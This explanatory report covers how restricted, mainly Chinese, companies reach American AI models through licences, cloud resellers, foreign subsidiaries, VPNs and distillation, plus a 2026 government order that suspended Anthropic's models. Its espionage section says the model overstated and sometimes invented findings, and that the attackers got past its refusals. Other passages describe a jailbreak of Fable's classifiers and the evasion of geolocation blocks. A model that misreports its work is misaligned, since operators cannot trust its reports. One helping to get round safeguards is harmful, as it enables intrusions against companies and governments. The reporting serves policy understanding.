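| October 2025 | Exclusive until artificial general intelligence | Azure only, until the same point | Models and products to 2032 |
| April 2026 | Non-exclusive | Any cloud company | Models and products to 2032 |

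In January 2025, Microsoft (2025) still described a contract under which OpenAI's API ran only on Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. Under the October agreement, the exclusive rights last until OpenAI has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, and an independent panel has confirmed it. The agreement also confirmed that Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI, a stake worth around $135 billion.

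Under the terms in that October announcement (Microsoft, 2025), Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods last until the panel confirms AGI or until 2030, whichever comes first. The weights, the architecture and the code for running and adapting the models do not count as research, so Microsoft keeps its rights to them for longer. A licensee with the weights can serve a model to millions of customers, but if it also had the research methods it could learn to build the next model, which is probably why OpenAI wanted tighter limits on the methods.

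Early in 2026, OpenAI announced a partnership with Amazon. OpenAI and its older partner, Microsoft, said in a joint statement that Azure remained the only host for "stateless" API requests, which a model answers without any record of earlier ones. Even stateless requests that came through the Amazon partnership would run on Azure.

OpenAI removed this restriction two months later. Microsoft (2026) announced in April that its licence was now non-exclusive and that OpenAI could serve all its products through any cloud company. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, which *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* puts at 20%, up to an undisclosed limit. Prior (2026) reports in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* that Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from its arrangements with OpenAI, including this share, in the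 year to June 2026.

Microsoft lost its exclusivity but none of its access. It can still run OpenAI's models and sell their use until 2032.

### What Chinese companies can use through Azure

OpenAI has never officially offered its services in China. In June 2024 it told developers there that it would block their access to its API from July. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reports that Alibaba and the Chinese AI company Zhipu promptly invited those developers to switch to the two companies' models.

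Microsoft, however, told PYMNTS that eligible customers in China would keep their access through models running outside the country, and that OpenAI made its own decisions as an independent company (*Microsoft Won’t Follow OpenAI in Blocking China’s Access to AI Models*). The South China Morning Post's *Microsoft maintains AI services in Hong Kong* reports that the company gave the same answer about Hong Kong, where OpenAI's services are also officially unavailable.

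Chinese customers can use two Microsoft clouds, one outside mainland China and one inside it. Chinese telecoms rules have generally kept foreign companies from running public clouds in mainland China themselves, so Microsoft licenses its cloud technology to a Chinese company, 21Vianet, which runs the mainland service in its own data centres. Customers need a separate account for that service. Amazon has similar arrangements with the Chinese companies Sinnet and NWCD. In 2017 Sinnet bought the hardware of Amazon's Beijing cloud for up to 2 billion yuan.

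A supplier needs an export licence to install advanced chips in a partner-run cloud in China, even when a Chinese company such as 21Vianet operates it, because the chips are physically in the country. Chinese customers instead reach OpenAI's models over the internet at a Microsoft data centre in Singapore, according to ifeng's *微软当起倒爷* (2026). The partner-run clouds have mattered much less for access to American AI than Microsoft's ordinary cloud abroad.

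In October 2024, Microsoft ended access to Azure OpenAI Service for individual developers in mainland China but kept it for businesses. Feng, in *Microsoft closes Azure subscription for individuals to access OpenAI in mainland China*, attributes this to local regulation. According to Yicai Global's *Microsoft to Stop Azure OpenAI Service for Individual Developers in China*, Azure had been the only compliant way for people there to use OpenAI's models since OpenAI withdrew.

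The business customers are very large. ByteDance has usually been Microsoft's biggest AI customer in recent years and is on track to spend more than $1 billion a year on Microsoft's AI and cloud services, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Makes Big AI Inroads in China by Selling OpenAI Models* (2026). Ant Group, Meituan and Tencent also buy a lot. Azure also offers these customers other developers' models, though not Anthropic's (Constantin, *ByteDance is Microsoft's biggest AI customer*, 2026). Microsoft's AI revenue from China rose 400% in the year to June 2024, ifeng reports, and at least doubled the year after.

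These figures come from unnamed people and internal presentations, and the $1 billion includes ordinary cloud services. But several outlets have given similar accounts, and Microsoft doesn't dispute that it sells to Chinese companies. AsiaOne's *Microsoft retreats in China* (2026) reports that Microsoft considered leaving the country in 2023 but stayed partly because of its profitable business with companies like ByteDance that need Western technology for their operations abroad. Most of the spending on AI models supports business outside China, according to The Standard's *Microsoft powers ByteDance and other Chinese tech giants with AI models*.

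In November 2026, The Information's *Microsoft Nears $500 Million Deal to Sell AI to ByteDance, Irking OpenAI* reported that Microsoft was in advanced talks to sell ByteDance roughly another $500 million of AI, mainly OpenAI's models. CNA's *US lawmakers seek Microsoft briefing on reported AI deal talks with ByteDance* (2026) reports that American lawmakers soon asked Microsoft for a briefing. The talks came more than six months after Microsoft's licence stopped being exclusive. ByteDance's access had always depended on Microsoft being both entitled and willing to sell the models.

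OpenAI has complained to Microsoft that Chinese companies use answers from OpenAI's models to train their own. *ByteDance nears $500m Azure deal for OpenAI models, The Information reports* (2026) notes that The Information did not report that ByteDance had done this. According to ifeng, Microsoft says it monitors for abuse automatically and sells only to established companies in China. OpenAI also has a financial reason to be annoyed, because it apparently earns nothing directly when Microsoft sells OpenAI's models to ByteDance. Under the April terms, Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of revenue.

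OpenAI's own practice is less strict than its complaint suggests. The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms* (2026), citing a *Financial Times* investigation, reports that OpenAI and Google confirmed supplying AI services to the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The sales were legal, although the Pentagon lists all three parent companies as having alleged links to China's military. Azure is therefore one of several ways for a company with an office in Singapore to get access to US AI services.

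American export law didn't forbid Microsoft's sales to China, but they get around a private company's policy. ByteDance is a customer of OpenAI's licensee, Microsoft, rather than a licensee itself. It receives outputs while Microsoft keeps the weights. Microsoft could therefore end ByteDance's access quickly, whereas Hygon still had AMD's design after AMD stopped helping.

### Licences that come with the staff

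Three deals between American companies show how closely a licence can resemble a takeover. None of the deals involves a restricted country, and the regulators concerned with them are those who review mergers.

**Microsoft and Inflection.** In March 2024 Microsoft agreed to pay Inflection, a start-up that made a chatbot called Pi, about $650 million. According to press reports, roughly $620 million was for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's models, and the rest was for a promise not to sue over hiring. Microsoft hired two of the three founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, and most of the roughly 70 staff. Inflection continued as a legal entity and turned to selling AI to businesses.

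In August 2024 Google took a non-exclusive licence to the language models of Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters. It reportedly paid $2.7 billion. The two founders, both former Google employees, returned to Google with about 30 of the company's 130 staff. Character.AI kept its product but stopped trying to build leading models of its own.

In December 2025 Nvidia took a non-exclusive licence to the technology of Groq, which designs chips for running trained models quickly. The reported price was $20 billion, nearly three times Groq's valuation three months earlier. Groq's founder, Jonathan Ross, and other senior people moved to Nvidia, while Groq kept running its cloud service under a new chief executive.

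All three licences were non-exclusive, probably because of American merger law. US officials can treat an exclusive licence as the purchase of an asset, which may require the buyer to notify them and wait, but they don't treat a non-exclusive licence that way. Inflection remained free to license its models to anyone, but a competitor would have gained little from a licence because a model quickly loses value if nobody is left to improve it. Hiring Inflection's staff therefore gave Microsoft most of the benefits of an exclusive licence.

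In September 2024, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that the hiring and the licence in the Inflection deal together amounted to a merger it could review. It then cleared the deal because it saw little threat to competition.

If a Chinese company tried the same thing with an American chip designer, calling the deal a licence rather than a purchase wouldn't help, because export officials look at whether controlled technology reaches a foreign person. Under the EAR, even showing controlled technology to a foreign employee inside the United States can count as an export. CFIUS could also step in if the deal amounted to taking over a business. The rules are less effective at controlling experience. An engineer who moves to Shanghai isn't allowed to take a controlled design along, but will remember which approaches failed, and a company can hire people for that knowledge without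 a licence agreement.

### Licensing model weights abroad

For a short time, American export rules included a control designed for licences that deliver a model. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created export control classification number (ECCN) 4E091 for the weights of the most advanced closed models. According to Faegre Drinker (2025), it applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That is about as many operations as the 15,000 chips Tencent rented could perform in ninety days, and about thirty times as many as DeepSeek used to train V3.

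The Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned that a thief could copy model weights and send them anywhere instantly, so it wanted developers to store the weights of the most advanced models abroad only under strict security conditions. Open-weight models needed no licence, in line with the bureau's general practice for published technology. The bureau also imposed no new restrictions on using a model through an API, because it wanted people around the world to keep benefiting from models whose weights they couldn't hold.

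If the control had applied to Azure, it could have set security conditions for a copy of OpenAI's weights in Singapore, but it would not have stopped ByteDance from sending requests to that copy.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* also added a warning for cloud companies that help a foreign-headquartered customer train a model above the threshold in the United States. Taking the model's weights home would have been an export. This would have partly closed the gap described earlier, because a Chinese company renting chips in Virginia could have trained such a model there but would have needed a licence to take the weights home.

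Officials never enforced the control, and no rule written specifically for model weights has replaced it since the November 2026 rule removed it. Closed weights most likely now fall into EAR99, the EAR's catch-all category for ordinary items, unless the model was built for a purpose that is itself controlled. An EAR99 item needs an export licence if it is going to an embargoed country such as Iran, to a company on the Entity List, or to a user the exporter knows is working on certain weapons or for military intelligence. Exports to most other commercial customers, including most in China, don't need a licence.

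An American developer could probably license its closed weights to an unlisted Chinese internet company for civilian use without seeking BIS approval. No leading developer is known to have done so, and such a deal would hand its most valuable property to a likely competitor. For now, developers' own caution restrains these deals more than any published rule does. The government can also intervene with a single company, as it did in June 2026 with an order on Anthropic's models, which the next section covers.

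A contract does little to restrain a licensee who already has a model's weights. Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models under a licence that anyone can accept, and the terms for the early versions prohibited military use. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army had used one of these models to build a military intelligence tool. Meta said the use was unauthorised, but it had no way to disable the researchers' copy.

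## Using the models through APIs and products

People can use a leading AI model through a chatbot or an API without having its weights or the chips that run it. They pay the provider a monthly subscription or a small fee for each fragment of text they send or receive.

Some products do more than answer questions. Claude Code, Anthropic's assistant for programmers, runs on the programmer's own computer, where it reads and edits files and runs commands, while the model stays on a distant server. An engineering team that uses Claude Code for a year never gets the model, but it keeps the software it has produced even if Anthropic then closes the account.

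A model works just as well for a restricted company as for anyone else. The company's difficulty is getting an account and keeping it.

### Indirect accounts

Restricted users have reached American models in at least four ways without signing up under their own names.

| Route | Whom the developer sees as its customer | Reported example |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign subsidiary's account | A company in, say, Singapore | Ant and Claude |
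| A cloud reseller | The cloud company | ByteDance and OpenAI's models on Azure |
| Another company's product | The maker of the product | Users of Manus, which its makers built partly on Claude |
| A resold or disguised account | A private individual abroad | Customers of "transfer stations" for Claude |

Providers can differ on whether they allow the same arrangement. For instance, OpenAI and Google sold to the Singapore subsidiaries of large Chinese companies, but Anthropic's ownership rule forbids such sales.

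When users reach a model through a reseller or another company's product, the developer depends on that company to screen them. When Microsoft sells OpenAI's models to ByteDance, Microsoft decides whether ByteDance is an acceptable customer. If a start-up builds an agent on Claude, Anthropic sees the start-up's account and requests from people it may not be able to identify. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, counts such products among the main ways models that never leave the United States become available worldwide.

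A "transfer station" is a service that relays its customers' requests through Claude accounts held abroad. It hides who the customer is, but Anthropic can still read the requests. The customer also has to trust the service's operator, who can read the requests too and could pass them to a cheaper model without anyone noticing.

Individuals can also disguise their location. *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions* reports that people in China can generally use Western tools such as ChatGPT by combining a virtual private network (VPN), which hides a user's location, with foreign phone numbers and payment methods. Anthropic is stricter, and Chinese users often complain that it has suspended them without warning despite these precautions. Even so, when Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, Chinese social media immediately filled with impressions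 from people who had tried it.

### Ant, ByteDance and Alibaba

The best-documented corporate cases come from a *Financial Times* investigation of 2 July 2026. According to OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude*, people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the financial company Ant had given employees corporate Claude accounts. Employees used the accounts through Ant's intranet, which is connected to its Singapore entity.

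In 2026, ByteDance began reimbursing engineers for personal Claude subscriptions rather than providing access itself, according to five employees. The engineers connected through VPNs. ByteDance was therefore paying for a service that Anthropic had barred it from using, although the individual engineers were the ones breaking the terms. ByteDance could already buy OpenAI's models from Microsoft, so its engineers presumably wanted Claude in particular.

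*Anthropic targets loopholes used by Chinese firms to access Claude, FT reports* (2026) adds that these practices reportedly violate Anthropic's terms of service but not American or Chinese law. It also says some companies reached Claude through foreign subsidiaries and cloud services, including Azure. According to later reporting, covered in the previous section, Microsoft does not offer Anthropic's models to its large Chinese customers. Microsoft may have closed that route in the meantime, or it may not have recognized the subsidiaries as Chinese.

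None of these reports gives the number of employees involved. The largest published count of disguised use is for training rival models, which the next section covers. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese developers had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through thousands of fraudulent accounts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026).

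Anthropic responded by looking for signs of a Chinese user behind a foreign account, such as the computer's time zone, and by shutting down accounts that served transfer stations. A time zone is weak evidence on its own, since a French engineer visiting Shanghai may have the same one as a ByteDance employee. Providers therefore have to choose between cutting off some legitimate customers and serving more prohibited ones while they wait for better evidence.

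Users found hidden code in Anthropic's Claude Code that could flag people who were based in China or linked to a Chinese AI laboratory. The Decoder's *Claude Code's complicated China problem* reports that an Anthropic employee, Thariq Shihipar, described it as an experiment from March to stop account abuse. Alibaba then banned its staff from using Claude Code at work and classed it as "high-risk" software, according to Shen's (2026) *Alibaba bans staff from using Claude Code over Anthropic spyware concerns*.

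Alibaba's ban on Claude Code implies that its employees had been using it even though Anthropic's terms already prohibited them from doing so. AsiaOne's *Alibaba to ban employees from using Anthropic's coding tool, source says* (2026) describes the tool as popular among programmers in China despite the restrictions. A company's own security department may be better at stopping this use than the provider, because it controls the employees' computers.

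American companies have lost access as well. Goldman Sachs removed its Hong Kong staff's access to Claude in April 2026, and JPMorgan did the same some months later because of the wording of Anthropic's terms, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Faces More Scrutiny Ahead of IPO*.

### What product access is enough for

In September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign in which a state-sponsored group used Claude Code against about thirty technology, finance and chemical companies and government bodies. It disclosed the campaign in November and attributed it with high confidence to the Chinese state. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) calls it the first publicly reported case of a largely autonomous cyberattack at scale outside a laboratory.

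The group left an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work to the model, from surveying the targets' networks to sorting the stolen data. People stepped in at a few decision points. Only a small number of intrusions succeeded. The model also overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the operators had to check its work by hand. The 80 to 90 percent estimate therefore doesn't measure how well the model did its share.

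Still, chip controls could not have prevented this, because the group needed no chips or weights of its own. It came from a country that Anthropic does not serve, but it used a commercial product to do work that would otherwise have occupied a team of skilled people.

Such work is also cheap. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that the best public models could complete more than half of a realistic simulated attack on a company, and that a full attempt cost about £65. Eighteen months earlier, models had made almost no progress on the simulation.

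A government evaluation that Woodward and Rogoyski describe allows a rough comparison between using a stronger model and possessing a weaker one. In July 2026, the British and American AI testing institutes examined Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose developer was about to publish the weights. In a 32-step exercise on a simulated corporate network, which would take a human expert about twenty hours, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the leading American models. Kimi K3 completed the exercise once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models completed it six or seven times.

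An attacker would do better with the American models if it could switch off their system-level safeguards, as the testers did to measure the models' full ability, but an ordinary customer cannot do that.

Most users have no interest in cyberattacks. For a company like Ant or ByteDance, the main benefit is faster programming, including for its own AI research, and the product provides that benefit in full.

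### What it does not give

A customer can use a hosted model only from a network connected to the provider, directly or through a middleman. A military or intelligence service keeps its most sensitive systems off the internet, so it can't use an American company's API on them. It could copy documents to a connected computer, but it would then be sending its secrets to the United States. If it had the weights of a model, even a weaker one, it could run that model inside its own closed network.

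The provider also decides which requests to answer, which can greatly limit what users get from a model. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards and was meant for the general public, while Mythos has fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that smaller AI systems called classifiers monitor each exchange and block requests that look dangerous. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, to leave a margin for error.

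A Fable customer gets most of the model's abilities, but not the offensive hacking skills that would interest a foreign intelligence service most. Withholding those skills depends on the classifiers, and Anthropic concedes that probably no model can be made fully resistant to "jailbreaks", techniques for getting round its safeguards. A jailbreak may unlock one narrow ability or a wide range of them. The espionage group got past an earlier model's refusals.

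Anthropic can also review past use. With Fable, it began requiring 30-day retention of customer data to investigate jailbreaks. This kind of monitoring ended the 2025 campaign, but only after some intrusions had succeeded, and the group kept whatever it had stolen. The developer has no such record when a user runs downloaded weights on its own machines.

A hosted model is also the easiest form of AI to take away. A customer who loses an account keeps its past outputs but cannot generate new ones. In June 2026, every user of Fable 5 lost access at once, including those in the United States.

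### The order of 12 June 2026

Ten days before the order, President Trump had set up a voluntary scheme for companies to show the government advanced models before release. The law firm HSF Kramer notes that the executive order behind the scheme expressly created no mandatory licensing. Anthropic had already given the government a preview of Fable. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) reports that agencies within the Commerce Department had tested the model and approved it for launch.

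The trouble began when researchers at Amazon, which had invested $13 billion in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed the matter with officials on Friday 12 June. People familiar with the discussion told The Irish Times that he had raised concerns about leading models in general rather than Anthropic in particular.

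At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department, signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick. Under the letter, the company needed a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. HSF Kramer says the department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply.

Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. Blocking only users outside the United States would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreigners inside the country, such as a Canadian in Boston. Anthropic's other models stayed available. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company objected to recalling a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over what it considered a narrow jailbreak.

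The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the jailbreak had exposed a few minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find.

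Anthropic later reported that Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic said it gave the same demonstration task to eight other models, including one of its smallest, and all eight succeeded. The company had an obvious interest in this result, but the claim was specific and easy for the government to check.

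Some observers suspected a political motive. The Pentagon had already labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the new order. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. That is hard to explain if the government was concerned about those abilities, but it doesn't establish a political motive.

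In a second letter on 26 June, quoted by Reddie, Lutnick said he had found "appropriate safeguards" for giving "certain trusted partners" access to Mythos 5. A licence was no longer necessary for the organisations on an attached list, for their foreign employees, or for Anthropic's foreign employees. The partners were American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not restore access for Fable's customers. The more dangerous version of the model came back before the safer one because Commerce could name the people who would use it.

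OpenAI launched its own next model the same day, at first only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It did so at the government's request without receiving an export order.

Commerce lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, nineteen days after the letter. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also refused more harmless programming requests. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to important new models, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* attributes the release to these commitments. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls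 the outcome a fragile truce.

Foreign customers learned that their supply could be cut off. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy. For those nineteen days, an Australian bank with a lawful account had no more access than a ByteDance engineer using a VPN.

Anthropic also changed its privacy policy during the shutdown to allow it to collect data on citizenship and nationality. HSF Kramer presumes that the purpose was compliance. If the company collects the data widely, it may be able to obey a similar order in future without cutting off Americans.

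### Is a prompt from abroad an export?

When someone in Toronto sends Fable a question and gets an answer, the model stays where it is. Commerce nevertheless used export law to stop the exchange. To defend the order in full, it would have had to establish three things:

1. The model is an item that the EAR cover.
2. A foreigner who sends a prompt and receives a reply has received that item.
3. The law allows the department to demand a licence by letter for every foreigner in the world.

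The EAR cover "technology", defined as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item. A model's weights fit this definition best, and Rozenshtein calls them the actual technology, but the order named the models themselves. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says this would be the first time Commerce had treated a model, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The department did not identify any item that Fable's information was needed to develop, produce or use.

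There is also an exception for published material. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers it a plausible defence for Anthropic, because so many people had access to the model. The defence seems weak, because Anthropic had published neither the weights nor the code, and letting the public query a model is different from publishing it.

Treating a model's reply as a transfer is the hardest step for the government. It conflicted with BIS's long-standing position that foreigners who only use hosted software have not received an export. Fable's users get an answer and never see the weights, architecture or source code.

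For foreigners inside the United States, Commerce relied on the "deemed export" rule, under which showing them controlled technology can count as an export. The rule applies only if the company actually releases the technology, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access is not enough. Anthropic probably does release technology to a foreign engineer who works directly with the weights, but almost certainly not to a customer who asks Fable to correct a spreadsheet.

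The government could answer that the replies give away the technology, because a rival can train its own model on enough of them. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which machines run. An expert can sometimes work back from object code to the source, but the rules on deemed exports still exclude object code. It is hard to see why the possibility of laborious extraction should make a chatbot's answers a release when it doesn't make object code one.

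That comparison is good but not decisive. It assumes that extraction is difficult, yet Anthropic itself has complained of rivals extracting on an industrial scale. Even so, a rival that trains on Claude's answers copies some of its behaviour but does not obtain its weights, and most of Fable's users were not training models.

Rozenshtein suggests that the government would have a better argument if it treated the model's individual answers as technology. If Fable told a foreigner how to build a controlled hacking tool, the answer might count as an export, just as an email with the same content would. This argument avoids the question of whether the user received the model. But it would justify controlling only dangerous answers, and the order stopped harmless ones too. To defend a complete ban on this basis, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to separate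 dangerous answers from harmless ones, which was the fact in dispute.

**The power to demand a licence from everyone.** The letter was an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a particular company that certain transactions now need a licence. Such letters take effect immediately, without public consultation, and BIS had used the same tool to restrict Nvidia's chip sales to China. As its legal basis, Commerce cited both a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and an EAR provision on military-intelligence users and uses in a specified group of countries, including China and Russia.

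Mayer Brown accepts that foreign intelligence services might well want a model with Fable's reported hacking abilities. But a rule about certain countries' intelligence services is an odd basis for denying access to a Canadian law firm. The interim-controls provision suits a worldwide order better because it isn't tied to a list of countries, but it still requires something that counts as an export.

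The government's critics also argue that the House would not have passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 if BIS already had the power to regulate remote access. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) likewise says that BIS did not then consider cloud services to be exports. This is fair evidence of how people understood the law, but it doesn't prove that BIS lacked the power, because legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt, and only one chamber had passed this one.

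Other laws might not have worked better for the government. The Treasury's sanctions already restrict some cloud services to Russia, but the statute behind them protects "informational materials", which might include a chatbot's answers. The unenforced export classification for model weights would have covered only copies of the weights, which nobody was proposing to release to the public.

The published arguments support the order only as it applied to people who could access the weights, and possibly to some dangerous answers. Its ban on all use by all foreigners went well beyond what BIS had previously said the law allowed. An agency may change its interpretation of a rule, but a court would probably have wanted a better explanation than a short letter to one company.

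Legion LegalTech, a company with staff in Canada who had used Fable, sued on 23 June. The Next Web (2026) reports that the company asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. It dropped the case once access returned, so no court ruled on the order. Diana Shutzer, one of the company's lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

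The November 2026 rule on rented chips did not settle the question either. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that the rule considerably narrows the old position on remote access but does not entirely overturn it. The rule also removed the classification for model weights, so the export rules now have fewer provisions specific to models than when Lutnick sent his letter.

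Congress may yet provide an answer. A bill that the U.S. House of Representatives passed in January would require the Commerce Secretary to keep congressional committees informed about planned regulations on remote access, including the risk each one addresses and its effect on the economy. This would make it harder to issue an order like the one in June by surprise. But the bill's supporters have focused mostly on rented chips. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Washington think tank IAPS, discusses the bill in those terms and criticizes the Senate version for defining cloud infrastructure too narrowly. Whether a chatbot conversation would count as remote access to a controlled item would depend on the bill's final wording and on whether BIS treats the model as a controlled item.

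## Training a rival model on a restricted model's outputs

A customer whose account Anthropic has closed still has Claude's past answers and can train its own model on them, which is called distillation. The customer holds that model's weights, so it keeps any skill the model gains. But it loses access to later improvements, and when Anthropic releases a better model, the customer has to regain access if it wants to copy the new abilities.

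### What the student learns from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each one, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which often has more than 100,000, and then picks one. After "The capital of Australia is", a model might give "Canberra" 90%, "Sydney" 6%, and all the other tokens the remaining 4% combined.

Google researchers introduced distillation in 2015 as a way to train one model (the student) to match all the probabilities of another (the teacher). If p is the teacher's probability for a token and q is the student's, training reduces the sum of p × log(p/q) over the whole vocabulary. The sum is zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. From a single example about Australia's capital, the student learns that Canberra is right and that Sydney is a much more natural mistake than Tokyo.

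A customer who gets only text sees "Canberra" but not the percentages. Training then lowers −log q for that one token, which means the student becomes more likely to write it. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* argues that "synthetic data" would be a better name for this, but people now use "distillation" for training on either the percentages or the text alone.

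Text makes up for some of the missing information, because a long answer can include the working as well as the result. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) explains that a student model trained on written reasoning learns how to break a problem down. A teacher model can also grade the student's attempts or write new problems for it to practise on.

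Helen Toner told senators in April that distillation lets a developer speed up or skip some phases of building its own model, but cannot steal a model wholesale (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). Toner leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board.

A rough calculation shows why. If each of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic counted produced 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, more than 450 times as many, so the answers could not have replaced the text from which such a model learns language and general knowledge. (Programming sessions can run much longer than 2,000 tokens, but even ten times as many would not change the conclusion.)

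Training on the answers takes little compute by comparison. V3 uses 37 billion of its weights for each token, and training takes about six operations per weight per token, so one pass through 32 billion tokens needs about 7 × 10^21 operations. A cluster at the threshold of the November 2026 rental rule could finish that in under seven hours, whereas V3's original training would take months on the same cluster.

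Even the later stages need a lot of the developer's own computing. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, describes distilled data as mostly a "cold start". The big gains come afterwards, from reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. The model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. Generating those attempts takes chips. Distillation saves a developer more on data and failed experiments than on hardware, and Chinese developers have not behaved as if it made hardware unnecessary.

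### What Anthropic and OpenAI reported

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting Claude's answers through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives a separate count for each developer.

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Main abilities sought | What linked the accounts to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
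| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, politically safe replies | Request data that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, use of software tools, data analysis, computer vision | Request data that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, use of software tools | Request data, infrastructure and the timing of its product plans |

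DeepSeek is the best known of the three, but it accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges. At 2,000 tokens per exchange, its share comes to 300 million tokens. That could teach a model a particular skill, but it is very little data to account for a whole model's performance. The count covers only what Anthropic detected on its own service, so the true number may be higher.

Anthropic could observe the requests, accounts, payments and timing, but it had to infer who was behind the accounts and why they wanted the answers. Its case is strongest for MiniMax, because it found that campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model in the meantime, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Many ordinary customers also switch to a new model on its first day, but they don't usually send huge numbers of near-identical requests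 that exercise the same few skills.

Anthropic couldn't see the training runs, so it doesn't know which answers the three companies used or how much their models improved. It still claims that the labs' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. It can't establish that from its logs, and it has a commercial interest and a long record of supporting chip controls. Anthropic also argues that distilling at scale requires advanced chips, so chip controls also limit distillation. That argument is less convincing for training on the answers themselves than for the reinforcement learning that follows.

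OpenAI had made its own accusation eleven days earlier, in a memo to the House committee on China. Taipei Times (2026) reports that OpenAI said DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American work while training the successor to its R1 model, and that OpenAI had detected new, disguised methods of collecting outputs. OpenAI had begun raising the subject privately soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025.

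According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, the memo also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect American models' outputs automatically. If OpenAI identified the employees correctly, the code is better evidence of intent than a high volume of requests. As early as 2024, Microsoft's security researchers had reportedly noticed people apparently linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API.

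Other American developers have similar complaints. Lawfare mentions a case in which Google counted 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, and Mahmood, in written testimony to the House committee in April 2026, says xAI has made accusations too. Toner considers Anthropic's report the most detailed from the three leading companies.

### The agencies' advisory of September 2026

On 8 September, three US security agencies went further than the companies had. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) accuses six developers: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu). The agencies say the developers extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, over millions of exchanges since late 2024. They judged that the Chinese government probably knew about this, a weaker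 claim than that it ordered it.

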